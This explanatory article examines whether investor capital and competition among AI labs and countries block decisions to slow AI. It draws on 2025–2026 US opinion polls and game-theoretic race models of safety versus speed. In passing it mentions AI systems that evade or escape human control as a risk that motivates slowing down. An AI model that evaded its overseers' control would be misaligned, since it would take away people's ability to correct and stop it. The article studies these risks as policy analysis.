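# Can capital and competition override a decision to slow or stop AI development?

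## What does it mean to slow AI, and who wants it?

Slowing artificial intelligence (AI) means getting companies to build more capable AI systems, or release them to users, more slowly. The idea is popular in the United States, where 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press. They also noted that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were by then calling for a slowdown. Companies nevertheless kept releasing new models and AI features.

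People usually explain this by pointing to capital and competition. Capital here means the money that investors and lenders have put into AI companies, and the rights and expectations that come with it. Competition means rivalry between companies and between countries, above all the United States and China. A company that owes its investors a return may find it hard to slow down, and one with close rivals may be afraid to slow down alone. A simpler explanation is that nobody with the power to slow AI has ever decided to do so. Telling these explanations apart requires defining what a decision to slow AI would be, who could make it, and what would count as overriding it.

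### What could slow down, and who could decide

Development is the building of a more capable model. Deployment is releasing a model or putting it into a product. Either can slow while the other continues. Anthropic is a frontier lab, one of the handful of companies that train the most capable models (OpenAI and Google DeepMind are others). In April 2026, it released Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software, only to a vetted group of partners working on defense, according to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The restriction limited deployment but left Anthropic free to train a stronger model. A company could also stop training new models and spend years adding its current one to every phone and email program it can reach.

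Whether development or deployment matters more depends on the worry. People who fear losing their jobs to AI have reason to care about deployment, while those who fear a system escaping human control have reason to care about development as well, since a dangerous model could do harm before its maker sells it to anyone.

A slowdown reduces the speed of AI development, a pause stops it temporarily, and pacing ties its speed to progress in safety, so that the next model is delayed until the methods for controlling it are ready.

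A single company can decide to delay its own model immediately, but that doesn't bind any other company. All the leading companies together could hold back the whole frontier if each trusted the others to keep to the deal. A government can bind every company on its territory but has much less power over companies abroad. Several governments acting together would cover more of the world, though they would have to agree and then check on one another. Users can also refuse a product, which affects deployment directly and development only indirectly, through the company's lost revenue.

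### Three ways to override a decision

Capital or competition could override a decision to slow AI by preventing, reversing or evading it.

Prevention stops the decision from being made. For example, a lab's directors might want to hold a model back for six months. If their investors tell them that the next round of funding depends on the launch, the directors might drop the plan before it reaches a vote.

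Reversal means undoing a decision that has already been made. For example, a government might pause the training of larger models, and the legislature might repeal the pause a year later, alarmed that a foreign lab has pulled ahead.

Evasion means getting around a decision that formally remains in place. If one country forbids training runs above a certain size, a company can move its largest runs to another country and keep improving its models. Evasion can also happen on a small scale, as when a user switches off an AI feature and the next software update switches it back on.

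An outcome counts as an override only if money or rivalry caused it. A lab that delays a model to test it, and releases it once the tests come back clean, has not been overridden, because it carried out its decision. Nor has a legislature that lifts a pause because new research has made the danger look smaller, since it changed its mind for a good reason. Overrides are hardest to establish in cases of prevention, because no decision was ever made. Without evidence that someone who could have slowed AI wanted to, and that investors or rivals stopped them, any year in which AI failed to slow down would count as proof.

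### What Americans tell pollsters about the pace

The 64% figure comes from an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research survey of 2,140 adults, conducted September 24 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Another 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. The center's summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI in the United States was developing too quickly.

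Other pollsters got similar results earlier in the year. In a January Fox News survey, 59% said AI was moving too quickly, 33% said the pace was right and 6% said it was too slow, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a survey from February 17 to 23 in which 63% said too quickly, 19% said about right, 2% said too slowly and 16% were not sure. In a May Economist/YouGov poll, 71% said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

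These numbers are notable for their level, but they can't be read as a trend because the pollsters worded their questions differently and reached different people. Many more people said they were unsure in the Pew poll than the AP-NORC figures allow for, yet the share saying "too quickly" was nearly identical. This suggests that most of the undecided would otherwise call the pace about right, and that the majority saying "too quickly" is fairly firm.

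The majority's view is less clear, because "developing too fast" can cover both development and deployment. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose main concern was that self-driving trucks would take jobs, including his own. A rule against training larger models might do little for him, but someone who gives the same answer out of fear of losing control of AI might want that rule and have no objection to self-driving trucks.

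Americans have also become more negative about AI since 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which presents research with Bentley University, reports that 39% think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but no higher than the 40% in 2023. Among adults under 30, the share was 47%. Some 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years. These answers are about harm, and someone could give them without thinking that the speed of development matters.

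### From "too fast" to "stop"

People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, 2026, reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published twelve days later, similarly found more support for slowing down than for stopping. Given four options for what AI companies in the United States should do, 47% of respondents chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, so more than three quarters wanted at least a slowdown.

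Other pollsters have found majorities for a halt. The survey firm Verasight questioned 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025 for *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025). The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, asked about an immediate pause in a survey that October. In September 2026 the firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and to ban superintelligent AI outright. Common Dreams reported that more than two thirds agreed with the proposal.

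The AI Policy Institute ran the most useful test of how much such answers depend on the question, asking the same 1,007 likely voters several versions of it on June 10 and 11, 2026.

| Pollster | What respondents chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Favor or oppose a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% favor, 16% oppose, 17% not sure |
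| Future of Life Institute | Support for an immediate pause until developers prove safety | Just under two thirds support |
| AI Policy Institute | Agree or disagree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
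| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Over the same two days, 63% or 21% of the same voters supported a ban, depending on the alternatives offered. The institute thinks they were rejecting an unregulated industry more than asking for a prohibition, which seems right as far as the data can settle it. But the respondents came from online panels that people sign up for, which are weaker evidence than the random samples behind the AP-NORC and Quinnipiac figures. The standards option was also described attractively, with guardrails against bioweapons and against AI that evades human control, and the description didn't specify how much the standards would slow development. Strict standards could amount to a pause, while loose ones might only add a few weeks of paperwork for a lab.

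The Future of Life Institute's survey had similar results. Nearly three quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause, so many must have supported both. Approval of each option doesn't show which one people would choose. When offered a milder alternative, between a fifth and a third of Americans still choose to stop development.

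### When the question mentions China

In American politics, the standard objection to slowing AI is that China would take the lead. Ortutay and Sanders note that President Trump has opposed a slowdown on that ground. Voters hear this argument, but it does not persuade most of them to oppose a slowdown.

Fox News asked the mildest question in December 2025. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reported that 8 in 10 registered voters favored a careful approach to developing AI, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. That wording makes caution seem to have no downside, and few people oppose being careful. The polling firm Change Research included a downside when it surveyed 2,702 registered voters in early April 2026. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reported that a majority preferred stricter rules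 even if these might give China the lead. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it.

An older survey by America's New Majority Project, a political polling project, measured the effect of the argument by asking the same question twice. At first, about 19% of respondents preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. After they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, 33% did, while 50% still preferred limits.

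Americans also care about the rivalry with China. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that when researchers asked 2,000 people whether AI is a contest the country must win, the answer was "a resounding yes". Change Research found in March 2025 that most voters wanted to keep the American lead and to slow China's progress. Safety and leadership conflict only if slowing at home means falling behind, and when pollsters force that choice, people tend to put safety first. The AP-NORC respondents also put safety first. About 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said so of competing with China.

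### Does heavy use show what people really want?

A skeptic can reply that Americans tell pollsters AI is moving too fast but use chatbots anyway. Economists often trust what people do over what they say, an approach they call revealed preference. On that view, chatbot use is better evidence of what Americans want than their poll answers are.

The facts behind the objection are solid. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey of 1,397 adults, found that use and disapproval had risen together. The share who had used AI tools to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51%, while the share who said they had never used AI fell from 33% to 27%. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at the university, called the contradiction between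 use and trust "striking".

A person can use an AI tool and still want everyone to develop AI more slowly. Suppose they gain *b* from using a chatbot and lose *c* from a pace of development that they think reckless, and suppose that *N* people use such tools about equally. If this person alone gives up the chatbot, they lose *b* and reduce the harm by at most *c*/*N*. With a hundred million users that reduction is tiny, so they keep the chatbot. But if a rule made everybody give up the same benefit and removed the harm, they would gain from it whenever *c* is larger than *b*. Both choices make sense for anyone whose *c* lies between *b* and *N* times *b*, which is a very wide range. Drivers who keep to the speed of the traffic and vote for a lower limit are in the same position.

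Even this gives the skeptic's argument too much credit, because a slowdown in development would leave existing chatbots available. Using one today shows that a person values a current model, but it is weak evidence about whether they want its successor next spring or three years later.

People who say they know more about AI also seem to worry more about it. In the March Quinnipiac survey, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, against 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. This is weak evidence against the ideas that familiarity with AI eases concern and that using it shows approval, because the first group numbered only about 200 and the gap shrinks to 79% against 70% when the "somewhat concerned" are included.

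The objection still has some force, because people who find today's tools useful would probably find the next ones useful too, and a slowdown would delay them. Pollsters have included costs in their questions. In September, Quinnipiac's respondents backed independent safety standards for AI companies by 86% to 9%, "even if it slows down AI development". But such questions mention costs to the industry or to the country's standing. Support might well drop if they mentioned personal costs, such as a later cure for the respondent's own illness or a smaller pension because AI shares had fallen.

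### Why a majority is not yet a decision

A decision to slow AI would have to specify who must slow down, what they must stop doing, for how long, and what happens to a company that ignores it. Poll respondents who say AI is moving "too fast" haven't answered any of these questions. When polls ask about more specific options, respondents split between stopping, slowing and setting standards.

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, voters preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and mandatory review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. But the public has little faith in the government. Labow reported that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well, while 23% prefer the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. In the January Fox News survey, only 36% were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly. Trust in company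 leaders is even lower, with 74% of respondents to Quinnipiac's September survey having little or no trust in them.

To a politician, these numbers show a large majority that has not agreed on a measure and would not reward any party for passing one. More than two thirds of likely voters supported the Sanders–Casar proposal before its sponsors had introduced a bill. Lobbying or fear of China may explain some of the gap between public opinion and law, and where they do, that is prevention. Distrust and disagreement among voters could also explain much of the gap, and polls cannot show how much is due to each.

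The company heads who called for a slowdown in 2026, by contrast, can delay their own next models without a law or a majority. Whether any of their companies could withstand the consequences of delaying alone depends on what the others would do.

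## Why do rivals keep racing when each would prefer to slow down?

If only one company delays its next model, its rivals have time to overtake it, but if every company delayed, none would fall behind. Economists analyze such situations with game theory, the study of how people or firms choose when each one's result depends on what the others do. The simplest version of an AI race has two companies and one decision.

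### A game with two companies

Suppose Company A and Company B each choose whether to race or slow down, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the value of each outcome, first to A and then to B. These values cover everything the companies' leaders care about, including profit, reputation and the risk of an accident.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
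| **A races** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by slowing and 5 by racing, because racing lets it take B's customers. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing, because racing at least lets it keep up. A therefore does better by racing, whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs and also races. Each ends up with 2, although each would have had 4 if both had slowed.

When both companies race, they are in an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own choice. A company that slowed down alone would lower its payoff from 2 to 1. Both companies slowing down is not an equilibrium, because either could raise its payoff from 4 to 5 by racing. Game theorists call a game with payoffs in this order a prisoner's dilemma.

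Even if the heads of the two companies agreed that the race was reckless and promised each other to slow down, each company would still gain 1 by breaking the promise. An enforced penalty would remove that gain. If a government imposed a fine of 2 on any company that raced, a racing company would get 3 against a slow rival and 0 against a racing one, while a company that slowed would still get 4 and 1. Both companies would slow, and neither would pay the fine.

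So each company has a reason to ask for a rule that restricts it, as long as the rule also restricts its rival. A would oppose a fine on A alone, because it would make A slow down while B raced, leaving A with a payoff of 1. The incentive to seek a shared rule could explain why the heads of several AI companies kept building even as they asked in 2026 to be slowed down. But a company that didn't want to slow down could make the same request, expecting nobody to grant it. Support for a specific rule with penalties would be better evidence of what a company wants.

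If real companies are in this position, competition prevents them from choosing to slow down. That conclusion depends on the order of the payoffs, which nobody has measured for real AI companies. If racing alone were worth 3 instead of 5, perhaps because the leaders feared a disaster, the best response to a rival that slowed down would be to slow down too. The LessWrong forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that the real race has these payoffs, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) sets out conditions in which two rival firms would hold back without being forced.

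### Why more competitors mean less safety

The two-company game leaves out how racing makes AI dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) added this in *Racing to the Precipice*, and later models of AI races built on theirs. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety, wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The enmity *e* measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

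Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also makes its own victory more dangerous. That costs it *ε* times its chance of winning, which is 1/*n* when all teams behave alike. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

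*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose full safety. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance rises to 80%. The number of teams matters because a team with a small chance of winning will seldom face the danger it has added, but it gains just as much advantage from reducing safety. Halving enmity removes the risk entirely for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

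Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information usually makes the race more dangerous. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader can see how close the runner-up is, and in a close race it gives up most of its safety to stay ahead. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides a budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe but slows the firm down because, for example, a chip running safety tests can't be training the next model.

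The paper then compares industries that have the same total resources but different numbers of firms. With more firms, each one shifts more of its budget to speed, so the same chips and staff produce AGI sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe. A single firm that owned everything would gain from speed only by getting the prize earlier. A firm with rivals also gains by taking the prize from one of them, which is worth a great deal to that firm but nothing to the industry as a whole.

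### Racing for a prize with negative value

As firms cut safety, reaching AGI becomes less attractive. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size, which depends on how many firms are competing. A firm that reaches AGI can expect to benefit only if the market is smaller than this. In larger markets, the danger is so great that even the winner can expect to lose more than it gains, yet the firms still race. Wioletta Dziuda gave the reason in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*: "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win.

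Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 20, and that the firm that builds it gains 10 if there is no catastrophe. The builder can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and any other firm can expect −0.4 × 20 = −8. If two evenly matched firms race, each has an equal chance of winning, so each expects −5. A firm that drops out while the other continues expects −8. So both race, although both would be at 0 if neither did.

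This reasoning is weakest where it assumes that dropping out leaves the danger unchanged. If a firm believed its exit would bring the chance of catastrophe below 25%, it would expect to lose less than 5 by leaving, so it should leave. A firm that thinks its rival is more reckless will instead expect its exit to raise the danger, which gives it even more reason to stay.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result using real options, a method from finance for valuing the choice between investing now and investing later. It describes a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. This contradicts the logic of nuclear deterrence, in which the threat of a large enough shared catastrophe makes both sides hold back. Deterrence works because a country that doesn't attack can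 expect to avoid retaliation, but a company that holds back can still suffer a catastrophe caused by a rival.

Giving firms more money or chips always brings AGI sooner on average, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the critical market size. When there are few firms, extra resources can lower the risk because each firm can spend on safety as well as speed, but above the critical size they raise it. A tax on chips could therefore increase the risk in a market of two or three firms and reduce it in a crowded one. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Determining whether the real AI industry is above the critical size would require knowing how dangerous AGI is and what firms expect to gain from it, and estimates of the danger vary enormously.

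Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too, because they no longer have to move as fast to beat it. In the two-company game, by contrast, the rival races regardless. The difference arises because real firms can choose among many speeds, so a firm may slow down a little without giving up the race. Estimating how much it would slow down requires numbers.

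### How much faster would rivals go?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of a race between three frontier labs. The race begins when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower gives researchers more time to learn how to make AI safe before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at one lab wipes out the value of all three. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and arriving a year before a given rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5.

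| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The rule in the last row would maximize the labs' combined payoff, and it comes close to a pause. That payoff excludes any harm to the public beyond the labs' own losses, so with these numbers the labs would want to nearly stop out of self-interest alone, if they could all be made to do so.

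To see why they race instead, Gan calculates how much a further month of delay must reduce the hazard (roughly, the accumulated risk of catastrophe) before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule, the only cost of waiting is that profits come later, and a reduction of 0.25% is enough. For a racing lab, the required reduction is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly cost of waiting for profits, *κ* is how strongly the contest rewards an early arrival, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, the first term is 3 × 0.25% = 0.75%. It is three times the figure for the common rule because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The second term is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%, and comes from the chance to take the prize from the other two. A racing lab therefore turns down any delay that would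 reduce the hazard by less than about 8.3% a month, 33 times the figure that would satisfy the labs jointly.

These results rest on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that three racing labs would spend 50% of their computing power on capability. The model therefore can't show that competition makes labs race this fast. It shows that if labs would race this fast despite so much danger, impatience and indifference to other people's losses are much too weak to explain it, and the prize for winning must account for the rest. The prize matters less when the danger is smaller. Gan averages two ways of dividing the difference in risk between racing and the common rule among its causes. By that average, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference when the full-speed risk is 75%,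 and 44% when that risk is 25%.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed stock of resources among more firms. Gan lets each new lab bring its own computers and still finds that more labs mean more risk, which strengthens the earlier results in one respect. If each new lab also brings its own share of hazard, individual labs may slow down in response to a newcomer, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

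Gan is less hopeful about promises. When one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gains much less safety than if the rule bound everyone. Rivals may even respond to a small slowdown by speeding up, if the prize is small compared with the rest of what they stand to gain. Requiring safety work has a similar weakness. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, but the labs would offset part of the benefit by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%.

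### Launching too early, or waiting for a rival to take the risk

Competition can also make companies deploy AI too early or wait too long, according to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026).

One model has two companies and two periods. Each company can launch its product immediately or spend the first period testing it. Launching reveals for certain whether the product is safe, and the company withdraws it if it isn't. Testing catches a dangerous product only some of the time. A company that launches first and whose product proves safe keeps more than half of the market when its rival follows. The two products may also be similar, in which case an accident with one warns the other company about its own.

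The table below applies their formulas to two invented cases. In both, the companies' products are so alike that either both are safe or both are dangerous. A safe product earns $1 billion per period from the whole market, and a dangerous one costs $1 billion in liability. If both companies sell, they share the profit or loss. In the first case, the chance that the products are dangerous is 52%, tests are perfect, and a first mover keeps 60% of the market. In the second, the chance is 60%, tests catch a dangerous product 75% of the time, and a first mover keeps 55%.

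| One company's expected profit, in $ millions | Perfect tests, large head start | Weaker tests, small head start |
|---|---|---|
| Both test first | 240 | 69 |
| It launches at once, the rival tests | 248 | 20 |
| It tests, the rival launches at once | 192 | 180 |
| Both launch at once | 220 | 100 |

In the first case, launching at once loses $40 million on average in the first period, and the companies learn nothing from it that they wouldn't have learned from the test. Their combined payoff is highest if both wait. But a company that launches alone has a 48% chance of holding 60% of a safe market. That chance is worth $288 million, or $248 million after the first-period loss, which is more than the $240 million each company would get if both waited. If its rival launches, a company also does better by launching ($220 million) than by testing ($192 million). So both launch, and each gets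 $220 million instead of $240 million, as in the game with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 1, where both players also end up worse off.

When the head start is smaller, each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the first mover in the first case kept 55% of the market, launching alone would bring it 224, less than the 240 it would get if both waited. But if its rival had already launched, a company would get 220 by launching too and 216 by waiting. So both might wait, or both might launch out of what Choi and colleagues call FOMO, the fear of missing out. A rumor that one company was about to launch could be enough to make both do so.

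The second case works in the opposite direction. A company that waits while its rival launches gets a free and perfect test. It enters and takes 45% of the market if the rival's product is safe, and otherwise stays out and loses nothing. Waiting is better whatever the rival does, so both companies wait and rely on their weaker tests, and each expects a payoff of 69. If both had launched, each would have expected 100.

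Premature deployment is therefore most likely when tests are good and being first is valuable. A company may gain from being first because its users' data improve the product, its better models help it write the next ones, or customers find it hard to switch. Free-riding on a rival's launch is most likely when tests are poor, the danger is larger and being first is worth little. If the danger is greater still, nobody launches early, with or without competition. Both distortions tend to be stronger when the products are more alike.

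"Too late" here means too late for the two companies' joint profits. If an accident would mainly harm other people, the public may be better off when both companies wait. The model also assumes that a company can withdraw a dangerous product without further harm. That assumption fits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice much better than a system that has escaped its developers' control, or one that anybody can download and copy. A rival's launch would be a very dangerous way to test whether systems of those kinds are safe.

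### An experiment with 338 people

All of these models assume that decision-makers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in such a race. They analyzed the choices of 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. Each participant played the head of a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. From the fifth round onward, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

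The player with more steps at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Every Unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% for someone who always chose Unsafe. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, and it cost them everything they had earned in the race.

Each round also paid a small amount. Unlike in the two-company game, players got more when both chose Unsafe (2 units each) than when both chose Safe (1 unit each), so choosing Unsafe together hurt them only through the setbacks. In a race of nine rounds, the average length under the rules, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 27 each when the maximum risk was 60%, and 7 when it was 90%. At 10% they would expect 61, slightly more than if they had always chosen Safe.

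Players were tempted to get slightly ahead. A player who chose Unsafe just once in nine rounds against a rival who always chose Safe would win the race and could expect about 100 units, even at the highest level of risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but people chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but it did not.

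The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved. Its members chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. But South Africans made up more than two thirds of this group and less than a quarter of the 60% group. Once the researchers took nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk into account, the difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was that players copied each other. In the main analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe roughly doubled if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. In the type of analysis they had registered in advance, the effect was smaller and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

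The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only if the analysis also included each player's first choice in the race (*p* = 0.048 with it, 0.113 without it). But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again.

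When researchers search the data after their predictions have failed, any patterns they find need a new experiment to confirm them. Even the copying is hard to interpret as cause and effect, because each player's choices depended on everything that had happened before. If one player always chooses Unsafe and the other starts copying in the second round, then from the third round on the first player also appears to be copying the second. Fernández Domingos and Han built a computer model with four simple strategies, two of which copy the rival's last move, and it reproduced the general pattern of results. But they chose those strategies after seeing the data, and the model fitted best when its players behaved quite randomly.

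A laboratory game can test whether a mechanism affects people at all. These players had no shareholders and little money at stake, and nothing suggests that they were unusually fond of risk. Many still chose Unsafe when they could lose everything they had won, and they seem to have done so more often after a rival did. If this copying effect is real, one company's reckless launch could lead others to launch recklessly too, even if their leaders would have preferred to be careful.

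The game can't show how much of AI companies' behavior this explains. Every participant had a rival, so the researchers couldn't compare them with people developing the technology alone, and the experiment doesn't establish that competition caused the Unsafe choices. A setback also reduced only the winnings of the player who took the risk, whereas the disasters in the models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues harm everyone.

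Companies also differ from participants playing for a few pounds. A board debates its decisions for weeks with lawyers and investors, which could make it more or less cautious than a participant with a two-minute time limit. The heads of AI companies also know one another, can make public agreements and expect to compete for years, whereas the players were anonymous, could not negotiate and played only about ten rounds together. A company that breaks an agreement can therefore expect its rivals to remember.

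## When can competitors hold back without being forced?

Companies that could ruin one another have a reason for restraint that ordinary competitors lack. In the earlier game, two companies get 4 each if both slow down and 2 each if both race, while a lone racer gets 5 and its rival 1. Suppose racing can also cause a disaster that leaves both companies with nothing, and they get these payoffs only if it doesn't happen. The expected value of each payoff is then the payoff multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. With a 10% risk, for example, racing alone is worth 5 × 0.9 = 4.5.

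| Chance of disaster if one races, and if both race | A's payoff if B slows | A's payoff if B races | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20% | 4 by slowing, 4.5 by racing | 0.9 by slowing, 1.6 by racing | Both race |
| 30%, 60% | 4 by slowing, 3.5 by racing | 0.7 by slowing, 0.8 by racing | Both slow, or both race |
| 60%, 95% | 4 by slowing, 2 by racing | 0.4 by slowing, 0.1 by racing | Both slow |

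When the risks are lowest, each company still does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so the companies are in the same trap as before. They need neither trust nor a regulator to slow down when the risks are highest, because each then does better by slowing regardless of the other.

With the risks in the middle row, each company does best by matching its rival. A company that races while its rival slows gets 3.5 instead of 4, and one that slows while its rival races gets 0.7 instead of 0.8. Each would be five times better off if both slowed than if both raced, but neither can bring that about alone. A little trust would be enough, because slowing gains a company 0.5 if its rival also slows and loses it only 0.1 if its rival races. Company A should slow if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that B will.

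It takes less danger to keep a slowdown going than to end a race. Slowing together becomes stable once a lone racer faces a 20% chance of disaster, because the expected payoff from racing alone then falls from 5 to 4, the same as the payoff from slowing together. But a company whose rival is already racing will slow only if joining the race would more than halve the chance of avoiding disaster. This condition is met in the bottom row, where joining cuts that chance from 40% to 5%, but narrowly missed in the middle row, where it falls from 70% to 40%.

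### Choosing a speed

Real companies choose how fast to go and can change their minds later. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh included both features in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, completed in September 2026, and found the same three kinds of outcome.

In their model, each of two firms chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (as fast as possible). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so one unit of capability is a year of work at full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g*. Since *g* is less than 1, firms can always advance faster than the threshold rises.

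Disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The yearly rate of disaster, called the hazard, can rise as the firm moves further above it. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing models stay risky until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns

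*profit* = exp(*αA* − *βB*)

where *α* is larger than *β* and both are positive. A firm racing at full speed adds *α* to the yearly growth of its own profit and takes *β* from its rival's. If both race, profits grow at the net rate *α* − *β*. If both pace, meaning that they advance exactly as fast as the threshold, profits grow at only *g* times that rate, but there is no danger.

Suppose companies discount future profits by 10% a year, net profit growth is 6% a year when both race, and *g* is 0.5. Joint pacing is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.03), or about 14.3 times a company's current annual profit. Joint racing with a constant hazard *λ* is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.06 + *λ*) times that profit. The two are equal when *λ* is 3% a year. For hazards that grow during a race, Fudenberg and Koh calculate an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under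 the growing hazard.

Their main result divides the possibilities into three regions. In the table's example, the 6% net growth is *α* = 10% minus *β* = 4%.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 3% a year | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 3% to 5% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 5% a year | Pacing only |

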